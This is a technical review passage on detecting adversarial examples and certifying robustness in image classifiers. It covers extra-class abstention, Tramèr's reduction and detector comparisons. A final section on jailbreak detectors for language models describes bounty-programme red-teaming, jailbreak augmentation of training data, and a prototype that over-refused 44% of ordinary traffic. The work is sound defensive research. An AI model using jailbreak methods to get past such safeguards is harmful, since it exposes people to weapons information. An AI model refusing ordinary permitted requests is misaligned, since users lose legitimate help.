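- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). The midpoint is 0.6 and the half-width is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.9.
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). The midpoint is −0.1 and the half-width is 0.2, which gives −0.3 to 0.1. After the negative bound becomes zero, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1.

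If a logit is h₁ + 3h₂, IBP bounds it between 0.3 and 1.2, but its real range is 0.4 to 0.9. The logit could reach 1.2 only if h₁ and h₂ reached their maxima at the same input. However, h₁ reaches 0.9 only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and h₂ is zero there. IBP ignores such dependencies between neurons, and the resulting error tends to grow with each layer.

The bounds are still valid, since the real range always lies inside them, but on an ordinary network they are often too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues found that a network can learn weights that keep the intervals narrow if its training loss includes the bounds.

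### The relaxed condition

Let z_y be the logit of the true class, z_a that of the extra class and z_k that of some wrong class k. An ordinary certificate requires that, for every allowed perturbation and every wrong class,

z_y − z_k ≥ 0

Sheikholeslami and colleagues relax this to

max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

so that either the true class or the extra class has to score at least as high as each wrong class. If this holds for all of them, no wrong class can come out on top.

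Suppose that IBP gives these bounds for a photograph of a cat:

| Class | Bound on the logit over all allowed perturbations |
|---|---|
| Cat (true class) | at least 1.0 |
| Extra class | at least 2.2 |
| Dog (wrong class) | at most 2.0 |

The ordinary certificate fails because the cat logit could be as low as 1.0 and the dog logit as high as 2.0. The relaxed certificate holds because the extra class beats the dog by at least 0.2 whatever the attacker does. The same check has to succeed for every other wrong class.

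In this example, the certificate does not guarantee that the network accepts the unaltered cat photograph. That photograph is one of the allowed inputs, so its extra-class logit is also at least 2.2, and the network accepts it only if its cat logit is higher than its extra-class logit.

Sometimes the correct class or the extra class has a higher logit than the wrong class under every perturbation, but which of the two does depends on the perturbation. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single value t, which the attacker can move between 0 and 1, and the logits are 3 − 2t for the correct class, cat, 1 + 2t for the extra class and 1.8 for the wrong class, dog. The cat and extra-class logits can each fall to 1.0, so comparing their separate lower bounds with 1.8 doesn't prove robustness. But their average is always 2.0, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average, so the larger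 logit always exceeds the dog's by at least 0.2.

The actual test uses this trick with adjustable weights. It looks for a weight η between 0 and 1 such that

(1 − η)·z_y + η·z_a − z_k ≥ 0

for all values of the last hidden layer within the IBP bounds. An η of 0 gives the ordinary certificate and an η of 1 relies on the extra class alone. With one extra class, Sheikholeslami and colleagues can find the best η exactly by sorting a finite list of candidates.

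### The training loss

The loss has three terms, which Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, write as

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_clean

L_clean is the usual cross-entropy on clean images. L_robust is the cross-entropy for the true class under the worst perturbation within ε, as in adversarial training. L_abstain is also a worst case over these perturbations, but the loss for each perturbed image is the smaller of the cross-entropies for the true class and the extra class. If a perturbed cat gets a probability of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.7 for the extra class, the two cross-entropies are 1.61 and 0.36, so the loss for that image is 0.36.

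The loss includes the other two terms because a network could make L_abstain very small by rejecting every input. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

Training replaces both worst cases with upper bounds from IBP. For L_abstain, let J_k be the most by which wrong class k could exceed the weighted average of the true and extra classes. The bound for one image is then

log(1 + Σ exp(J_k))

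summed over the wrong classes. If the dog were the only wrong class in the example with the table, J would be −0.2 and the bound about 0.60. Without the extra class, J would be 1.0 and the bound 1.31.

Unlike Grosse and colleagues, the defender makes no attacked copies of images and does not label perturbed images as the extra class. The network can therefore keep an image in its true class where the bounds allow it and use the extra class for the rest.

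### Certified and clean accuracy

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, converted from error rates that Baharlouei and colleagues list. IBP-CROWN is a variant of IBP with tighter bounds. All the networks had four convolutional layers and one dense hidden layer, which is small by current standards.

| Method | ε (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 49.49% | 31.56% |
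| IBP-CROWN | 8/255 | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| One extra class | 8/255 | 44.40% | 36.37% |
| IBP | 16/255 | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| IBP-CROWN | 16/255 | 33.94% | 23.20% |
| One extra class | 16/255 | 33.63% | 32.08% |

At 8/255, the extra class adds 3.3 percentage points of certified accuracy to the better of the two ordinary methods and lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points. At 16/255, it adds almost 9 points of certified accuracy with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. It makes sense that the extra class helps more with large perturbations, because the network can then keep fewer images provably in their true class, which leaves more images for which rejection could help.

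All of these accuracies are low. These networks classify less than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91% and 95% for the classifiers that Metzen and Yin protected. Ordinary adversarial training, the baseline for DUCAT, gives no proof but reached 82.9% on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A defender who wants the proof therefore has to accept a much less accurate classifier. The method has also been used only on small images so far. Baharlouei and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and say that even the fastest methods for training verifiable networks are limited to datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10, although Gowal and colleagues verified a network on downscaled ImageNet.

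### The cost of rejecting clean images

The certified accuracies in the table are based on two different guarantees. An ordinary certificate guarantees that the network labels the image correctly with or without an attack. The relaxed certificate also allows the network to reject the image, whether attacked or clean. A useless network that rejected every input would therefore have a certified accuracy of 100% under the relaxed certificate.

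Clean accuracy guards against this, because a rejected clean image counts as an error. But it combines rejections and wrong labels, which can have very different consequences. A defender would want to know at least what share of clean images the network labels correctly, what share it rejects and what share it mislabels.

On MNIST, the extra class roughly doubled the error on clean digits, from 2.27% with IBP alone to 4.74%, but it lowered the success rate of a PGD attack at an ε of 0.4 from 6.68% to 4.15%. If attacks are rare, the extra class causes more errors on clean digits than it prevents on attacked ones.

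Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, had already found that a classifier with an abstain option can reach an arbitrarily low error on adversarial examples if it abstains on enough clean inputs. They measured this with six attacks of their own and gave no proof, but a network with a certificate can make the same trade-off. They also found that training the classifier and the abstain option together reduced both kinds of error relative to a simpler baseline.

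Like Gong's and Yin's detectors, the network may be vulnerable to an attacker who only wants legitimate images rejected, because the certificate does not rule out a perturbation that moves a correctly labelled image into the extra class.

### Why one extra class can be too few

Baharlouei and colleagues, including two of the three designers of the original method, gave the network several extra classes. The network rejects any input it assigns to one of them. These classes are not paired with the original classes, unlike the dummy classes in DUCAT.

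The motive is clear from a toy example in which each input is a single number. The clean inputs, one third of the total, cluster around 0, and the adversarial ones form two equal clusters around −10 and 10. The network has no hidden layer, so with one extra class it can only split the line at one point. The paper puts the best split at 5, which catches the cluster around 10 but misses the one around −10, for an error rate of about 0.34. This is no better than flagging every input as adversarial, which is wrong only for the clean third.

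With two extra classes, the network can split the line at −5 and 5. Baharlouei and colleagues state that the error is then below 0.1, and their formula gives about 0.005.

A deeper network could do the same with one extra class, since one more layer can merge several outputs by taking their maximum, but IBP bounds get looser with each layer. In a small test with 400 points, IBP verified 14 points using the two extra classes of a two-layer network and failed on 13. In an equivalent three-layer network with one extra class, it verified 8 points using that class and failed on 21. The advantage of several classes therefore comes at least partly from the method of proof.

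### How extra classes collapse, and the remedy

Adding classes does not always help, because the extra classes can all end up covering the same inputs. Suppose that in the toy example both extra classes start out covering the right-hand side. Only the split closer to the clean data has any effect, and the best place for it is again near 5. Moving either split slightly does not help, so training stops with the left-hand cluster still undetected. Baharlouei and colleagues call this *model degeneracy*.

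The same effect appeared on CIFAR-10, where the certified accuracy of networks with one hidden layer improved as the number of extra classes rose from one to four and then declined. The network with ten extra classes did worse than the one with a single extra class.

Their remedy is a penalty for idle classes. With several extra classes, the test for a certificate uses a list of weights that add up to 1, one for the true class and one for each extra class. If an extra class gets almost no weight for any image, it contributes nothing to the proofs. The penalty is

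μ · Σ max(0, τ − η̄_m)²

where the sum runs over the classes that share the weight, η̄_m is the average weight of class m over a batch of training images, τ is a small threshold and μ sets the strength. With a τ of 0.05, a class with an average weight of 0.01 adds 0.0016μ, and a class above 0.05 adds nothing. The penalty forces no particular image into any class. It only makes it costly to leave a class unused across the whole batch.

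With the penalty, results on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same for any number of extra classes from 4 to 20. Baharlouei and colleagues recommend using as many extra classes as original ones, so that the defender doesn't have to search for the best number.

The next table compares the larger networks. β-CROWN is a verifier that gets tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether individual units are on or off. It is too slow to use in training.

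| Network | Verifier | ε (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra class | IBP | 8/255 | 44.40% | 36.37% |
| Several | IBP | 8/255 | 43.28% | 38.55% |
| Several | β-CROWN | 8/255 | 43.28% | 42.45% |
| One extra class | IBP | 16/255 | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| Several | IBP | 16/255 | 33.75% | 35.43% |
| Several | β-CROWN | 16/255 | 33.75% | 37.19% |

Baharlouei and colleagues claim a gain of more than 5% on CIFAR-10. These results show a gain that large only when the better verifier is used for the new networks but not for the old one. When IBP is used for both, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255.

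The β-CROWN figure at 8/255 is also doubtful. If it is right, no attack within that limit can bring accuracy below 42.45%. But the same paper reports that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of test images at the same ε, which leaves 39.71%. The two figures cannot both be right for a single network and a single definition of error. The clean accuracy printed beside the PGD result differs by 0.3 points, so they may come from different networks or use different definitions of error.

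At ε = 16/255, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy. This is impossible for an ordinary classifier, because the proof also covers the clean image. Here, the proof succeeded for some images that the network rejects instead of classifying even when they are clean. These make up at least 1.7% of the test images under IBP and at least 3.4% under β-CROWN. The real share may be much larger, since two thirds of clean images count as errors and the paper does not report how many of those are rejections. Such images could therefore account for much of the certified accuracy at this ε.

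### Certified detection without an extra class

Two recent approaches aim to give classifiers guarantees without training an extra class by IBP. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values, to model how close images of different classes come to each other in a network's features. If those features cannot change too fast as the input changes, then with probability at least 1 − τ, the system abstains on an adversarial example or the perturbation exceeds a certain size. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for every perturbation of a new image, because it is probabilistic and applies to altered copies of training images.

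Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, detect L2 perturbations using the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the next one. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its vector of logits never moves more than L times as far as the input. A perturbation of L2 size at most ε can then change the difference between two logits by at most √2·L·ε. Part of that change must erase the true class's lead before a wrong class can move ahead, so every adversarial example within ε has a margin of at most √2·L·ε. The detector rejects any input whose margin is below this bound.

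If L is 1 and ε is 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. For a clean image with a margin of 0.1, an attack within ε can give a wrong class a lead of at most 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the detector rejects the result. A margin of 0.6 exceeds the threshold, so no attack within ε can change the image's label.

This is very close to the rule of Wong and Kolter, because a margin below √2·L·ε is the same as a certified radius below ε. Zhang and colleagues compare their detector with one that uses the certified radius of SortNet, a type of network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At an ε of 0.3, their detector rejected 31.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the other rejected 59.0%. By the paper's formulas, the two rules should agree, so the difference probably comes from how each detector computes the radius.

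The table gives the share of clean images that their detectors rejected. The detectors on SortNet use the known constant, and those on VGG16, an ordinary network, estimate the constant near each input.

| ε (L2) | SortNet, clean rejected | VGG16, clean rejected | VGG16, attacks "certified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% |

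Both detectors caught every successful attack in these tests, and on SortNet the proof guarantees it. But the perturbations were tiny. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distance of 0.1 changes each value by less than 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and a distance of 0.5 changes it by about 2.3. At an ε of 1.0, the SortNet detector rejected 95% of clean images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting every input would satisfy their definition of a certified detector, so they report false positives alongside every detection rate.

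The last column means something different from the certified accuracies above. On VGG16 the estimate of L may be too low, so Zhang and colleagues check, for each attacked test image, whether the estimate was high enough for the theorem to apply. The check requires the clean original, which a defender never sees. It also covers only that one perturbation, and running the detector on the attacked image would already show that it was rejected. The 76.4% figure helps explain why the detector works, but it does not rule out untried attacks.

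Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for a wrong label with the largest margin. None of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. They also found that the detector rejects far fewer clean images when the underlying network is more robust. At an ε of 0.5, adversarial training of VGG16 cut the false positive rate of a second version of the detector from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of PGD attacks.

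## What a reported detection rate implies: Tramèr's reduction

Many trained detectors looked strong until someone attacked them properly, sometimes years later. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr shows how to judge a detection claim without waiting for such an attack. He proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every perturbation up to ε can build a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2 and never rejects an input. Researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so they know fairly well how much robustness a classifier can achieve. If a detection claim implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector's designers have made a breakthrough in robust classification or the claim is wrong.

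### The construction and its proof

Take a target network and its detector together as one system f, which either returns a class or rejects the input. Let x be a clean image with the correct label y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if

- f returns y for x itself, and
- for every other input within ε of x, f either returns y or rejects.

The *robust accuracy with detection* of f is the share of images on which f is robust. The first condition stops a system from scoring well by rejecting every input, but the relaxed certificate for an extra class does not prevent this.

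The new classifier g handles an input z as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f returns a class, return that class.
2. If f rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return its class.
3. If there is no such input, return a class at random.

Suppose that f is robust on x at distance ε and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z. There are three cases to check.

- If f accepts z, it returns y, because z is within ε of x.
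- If f rejects z and the search finds an accepted input z′, then z′ is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x. By the triangle inequality, z′ is at most ε from x. Since f accepts z′, it must return y for it.
- The search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x.

So g returns the correct class whenever f is robust on the image, and g's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is also at least as high as f's, since g returns the same class as f whenever f returns one.

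An example with one number per input shows why the distance halves. A clean cat image is at 0. The system f returns "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" above 5, and it rejects everything else, so it is robust on this image at an ε of 4. If an attacker moves the image to 1.8, f rejects it, and g searches from −0.2 to 3.8. The only inputs f accepts in that range are labelled "cat", so g answers "cat". If the attacker could move the image to 3.5, f would still reject it, but g would search from 1.5 to 5.5 and find only inputs that f labels "dog".

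Tramèr compares the reduction to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by replacing the damaged message with the nearest valid one.

The reduction has to search for an input near the image that the detector accepts, and checking every candidate is infeasible. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take nine levels, which gives about 10^2931 candidate images. A defender could try a gradient search instead. On an image where f is robust, every accepted input within the radius has the right class, so the search could fail only by finding no accepted input. But an attacker could look for images on which it fails. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the reduction implausible, at least with this approach.

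He also proves the converse, that a classifier g robust at ε/2 yields a system f robust at ε. The system runs g on the input, then searches within ε/2 for an input that g labels differently. If one exists, f rejects the original input; otherwise it returns g's label. Suppose g gives the correct label y to everything within ε/2 of x, so f accepts x. If f also accepted some z within ε of x under a wrong label k, then g would give k to everything within ε/2 of z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so g would have to label it both y and k, which is impossible.

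Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but it depends on that midpoint. A midpoint always exists under L2 and L∞, but not under L0 when two images differ in an odd number of pixels. The construction is Wong and Kolter's rule with an exhaustive search instead of a certificate. Like their rule, it rejects clean images that g labels correctly but not robustly.

### A detection claim at 8/255

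Tramèr opens with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a defence classifies 90% of images correctly under any perturbation up to 4/255. The second is that a defence with a detector either correctly classifies or rejects every perturbed version of 90% of images, for perturbations up to 8/255. He expects people to doubt the first claim, since the best classifier known in 2021 reached about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data. The second is harder to judge, but by the theorem it implies the first if we ignore the computation required.

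Detector papers seldom report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr works it out from the figures they do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + R)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and R is the share of clean images that the target network gets wrong. The formula subtracts all three error rates as if no two errors ever fell on the same image, so the claim a paper implies may be stronger than the formula suggests. An AUC alone gives no useful bound, so the formula can't usefully be applied to several detector papers that report only that.

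TRAIT, a recent detector that compares checkpoints from training, caught 97.9% of BIM attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a false positive rate of 1%. Assuming its target network classifies a typical 93% of clean images correctly, the bound is 1 − (0.01 + 0.021 + 0.07), or about 90%. If TRAIT's result held for every attack, it would almost exactly match Tramèr's second defence.

Classifiers have improved since 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. RobustBench does not rank CIFAR-10 models at 4/255, but this model's accuracy there must lie between those two figures. A classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255 would be remarkable, since it would be near the top of that range, but these figures alone don't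 show that it is impossible.

The comparison is more direct on ImageNet, which RobustBench does rank at 4/255. The best model there has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on clean images. A claim of more than about 62% robust accuracy with detection on ImageNet at 8/255 therefore implies a new record in robust classification at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the same is true of claims above about 75% at 16/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the true records may be somewhat higher.

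The converse implies that, with unlimited computing time, the top CIFAR-10 classifier could be turned into a system with about 75% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, as long as the classifier's AutoAttack score is close to its true robustness. The system's clean accuracy would also be only about 75%, because it would reject the 18% of clean images that the classifier gets right but not robustly. Yin's generative detection kept 37% robust accuracy with detection in the 2020 re-evaluation, even at the smaller size of 8/255.

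### The fourteen published detectors

Tramèr then applied the bound to published detectors whose results were easy to convert, comparing each claim with the best classifier he knew of at half the distance. In the 2021 workshop paper, he covered 13 detectors and found that 11 implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art, although the abstract listed for that workshop gives 10. In the final version, published at ICML in 2022, he added a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, and the count became 12 of 14.

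Two of the twelve are trained networks. Grosse and colleagues add an extra output class to the classifier, and Yin trains a separate detector for each class. The table lists these two and five of the others, whose first authors are Miller, Raghuram, Roth, Hendrycks and Jha.

| Detector | Dataset | ε | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
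| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Roth's and Jha's detectors are the two exceptions. "Far beyond" is also too strong for a few of the twelve, since the margin is four percentage points for Grosse's detector, seven for one by Feinman and colleagues, and two for one by Yu and colleagues, who claimed only 7% at a very large ε. For most of the rest, the margin is more than ten points.

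The figures are inflated mainly because most of these papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the detector. On CIFAR-10, their system had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of up to 20% and a miss rate of up to 19%. Subtracting these from 100% leaves 56%, so the reduction implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at half the perturbation distance. The best classifier at that distance reached 10%, so Tramèr thinks their attack was probably too weak.

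Their claim for MNIST fails for a simpler reason. It allows an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and a detector that flagged it would have to flag genuine 8s as well.

Some entries in the 2021 comparison may be out of date. Ma and Liu claimed at least 68% for their detector on ImageNet at 2/255, when the best classifier at 1/255 had 55%. The best classifier now has 62.12% at 4/255 and must do at least as well at 1/255, so 68% may now be achievable. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim still looks far too high, because it implies 76% at 5/255 and no model on the leaderboard gets more than 62.12% even at the easier 4/255.

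### Why the result casts doubt without refuting

The theorem shows what a reported detection rate implies, not that the rate is false. The implication is awkward because the theorem gives an explicit method for turning the unmodified detector into a robust classifier, with no further training data and all the extra computation done at classification time. The detector's designers would in effect be claiming that they could beat the best existing robust classifiers, given enough computation for an exhaustive search. The existence of a robust classifier would not in itself be surprising, since people easily recognize slightly altered photographs.

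How much doubt this should raise depends on whether computing power alone can make classifiers more robust. Tramèr thinks it probably can't, for two main reasons. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that in one artificial classification problem, greater robustness requires more data, no matter how much computing power is available. And adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its much lower robust accuracy on test images doesn't seem to come from a lack of computing power.

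Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Other researchers have constructed artificial problems in which only a slow classifier can be robust, and the second piece concerns computation used for training, whereas g uses it for search. Still, nobody has shown how to use slow search to make classifiers more robust on photographs. Many of the detectors in the review are simple statistical tests on a network's features, and it would be surprising if one of these tests made that possible.

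A designer could also reply that the paper only claimed to catch the attacks it tested. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the designer can no longer claim anything about other attacks. Gong's detector shows how much weaker that claim is. On CIFAR-10, against FGSM at an ε of 0.03 (about 8/255), it wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean images and missed 0.03% of attacks. The target network was 82.8% accurate on clean images, so if those rates held for every attack up to that size, the reduction would guarantee a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 82.7% at 4/255. In principle, Gong and colleagues could then have built a better classifier in 2017 than anyone had in 2021. But robustness at 0.03 also covers smaller perturbations, and the detector missed 99.7% of attacks at 0.01. Unless those fainter attacks failed to fool the target network, the paper's own figures contradict the stronger claim.

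A modest claim can also pass this check and still be wrong. Metzen's detector was over 90% accurate against the most damaging attacks, at an ε of up to 4/255 for the L∞ ones, so its two error rates added up to less than 20%. Its target network misclassified 8.7% of clean images. Together, these errors give a bound of about 71%, well below the 85% that the best classifier reached at 2/255 in 2021. The claim therefore passes the check, but attackers who knew about the detector defeated it completely.

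Results for certified defences closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier Tramèr found had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and the certified classifier with an extra class had 37% at 8/255. He takes this as support for the factor of two, although rejected clean images are counted differently under the certificate and under his definition.

The theorem does not cover attacks that paste a conspicuous patch onto an image. Researchers usually measure such a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality, which the proof needs.

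### Comparing detectors with one another

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because the target networks, attacks and false positive rates all differ. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore re-ran eight detectors in a single test framework on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The target networks classified 98.7%, 95.0%, 89.1% and 65% of clean images correctly, respectively. In every test, the attacker did not know about the detector and accepted any wrong label.

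Three of the eight learn from attacked images:

- *KD+BU* combines an estimate of how common an input's features are within its class with a measure of the target network's uncertainty.
- *LID* examines how an input's nearest neighbours are spread around it in the network's features.
- *NSS* computes 18 statistics of the pixel values that tend to be regular in natural photographs.

The other five (feature squeezing, DNR, MagNet, SFAD and NIC) train only on clean images. MagNet flags inputs that its autoencoders reconstruct badly, SFAD uses the target network's intermediate features to train classifiers that can abstain, and NIC models how each layer normally behaves.

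None of the eight detectors is a neural network trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. KD+BU and LID use logistic regression as their final step, and NSS uses a support vector machine. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Grosse, although KD+BU, LID and NSS raise the same problem of choosing which attacks to train on.

Aldahdooh and colleagues did not train all three detectors in the same way. They trained and tested KD+BU and LID on one attack method at a time, so each detector faced the attack it had learned. They trained NSS on PGD examples at six perturbation sizes, from about 0.03 to 0.5, and then tested it on all the other attacks as well. When tested on DeepFool, LID had therefore been trained on that attack, but NSS had not. This favours LID and KD+BU, since a real defender does not know which attack is coming.

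Aldahdooh and colleagues also used different false positive rates for different detectors. They set the threshold to reject 5% of clean images for feature squeezing and MagNet (1% for MagNet on MNIST) and 10% for DNR and SFAD. A detector that may reject twice as many clean images will generally catch more attacks, so a fair ranking would need the same rate for all. If attacks were rare, an operator would see far more false alarms than real attacks at either 5% or 10%.

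Rejecting 10% of clean images also makes a perfect detection score imply less. On CIFAR-10, a detector that did this and missed no attacks would have a bound of 1 − (0.10 + 0 + 0.109), or about 79%. At an ε of 8/255, this bound only matches the 2021 record for classifiers at 4/255.

The attacks also varied in strength. On CIFAR-10, the target network's accuracy fell to 0.8% under PGD at 8/255, 14.5% under FGSM, and 52.6% under an attack that rotates and shifts the image. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks, so their detection rate for the last attack is computed from about half of the images.

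Later comparisons test unfamiliar attacks more thoroughly, but they come from people who are presenting their own detectors and have an interest in the outcome. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) describes an experiment in which every detector was trained on a fast one-step attack and then tested on other attacks. The NSS detector recognized only two iterative variants of the training attack and failed on the rest. It had learned the traces of one family of attacks, as Gong's detector had with FGSM. The paper's own detector beat one based on the Mahalanobis distance by up to 19 percentage points, and its false positive rate stayed below 10%.

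*AED-PADA* (2024) tests five earlier detectors, including LID, on seven attacks absent from their training. Each detector's result is an average over ten versions, each trained on a different attack. Averaging makes the ranking depend less on a lucky choice of training attack, but it also hides how much that choice matters. The choice had a large effect in Metzen's transfer tests.

The comparison by Vashagh and Razavi-Far did use aware attackers. When their own verifier had not been trained against such attacks, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01, and the share of attacks it let through rose from 54% to 99.8%. An AUC of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, because the attacker made the altered images look safer than the clean ones almost every time.

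Even with that training, their results are not suspicious under the reduction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier flagged 38.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and the target network misclassified 7% of clean images. These figures imply a classifier with robust accuracy of at least about 27% at 4/255, which is far below the record.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) makes this kind of check easier by reporting the robust accuracy of the target network and detector as one system, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against attackers who know both. A reader can compare that figure with a classifier's accuracy at 4/255 without combining separate error rates first.

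## Trained detectors of attacks on language models

Developers of large language models also use trained detectors, mainly to catch jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help make a chemical weapon. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its response one token at a time. A detector can score the prompt, the response or both.

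### How a jailbreak differs from a small perturbation

In attacks on images, ε limits how far the attacker may change the original. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because the attacker can write a prompt of any length in any words, and there is no clean original to compare it with. The certificates and Tramèr's reduction both require a distance, so neither applies to jailbreaks.

Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. A program can check whether an image got a wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds if the response contains harmful information, and that depends on what the text means and how detailed it is. Researchers often have another language model grade the response.

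Jailbreak detectors also have a different task from Gong's detector, which flagged altered images whatever they showed. They should flag a harmful request even if nobody has disguised it, and pass a strange prompt that asks for nothing harmful. They have the advantage that a language model's response contains a lot of text to check, while an image classifier returns only a label.

### Training data from written rules

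*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic with two detectors separate from the model they protect, one for prompts and one for responses. Both are language models that the researchers fine-tuned for this task.

The training data come from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turn the rules into training data as follows:

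1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category in the list, then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The researchers augment the data by translating and paraphrasing the texts, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes.
4. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new ones.
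5. The researchers add harmless texts from outside contractors to keep false positives down.

Unlike the attacked copies in the image recipe, each altered text keeps its original's label, because the changes in step 3 preserve the meaning. For example, a harmless question is still labeled harmless after translation. This should discourage the detector from treating the alteration itself as a sign of an attack. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

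### Scoring a response as it appears

Users expect to see a response while the model is still generating it, so the output classifier has to score the response before it is complete. At every token, it estimates the probability that the full response will be harmful. If that probability passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

The training loss for a response of T tokens is

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

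where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the score after t tokens, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which acts as a regularizer, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the raw scores for four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. The system stops at the third token, even though the next score falls to 0.30. Training should therefore penalize even a single high score in a harmless response, so Sharma and colleagues replace each score with the highest one so far, giving 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.70. Only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights, which can make training unstable, so they start with the raw scores and shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

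A long response gives the classifier many opportunities for a false alarm. If every token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, the system would cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token responses. The actual share is smaller because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, but a detector for streamed text still needs a very low error rate per token.

### Two systems with different results

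The paper's best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype tuned for robustness. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bounty programme, and about 183 of them were active. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Participants knew the system's general design and had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

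Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it.

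The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules only for chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the augmented training data, it cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That increase in refusals is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. A system built the same way with rules for all four kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

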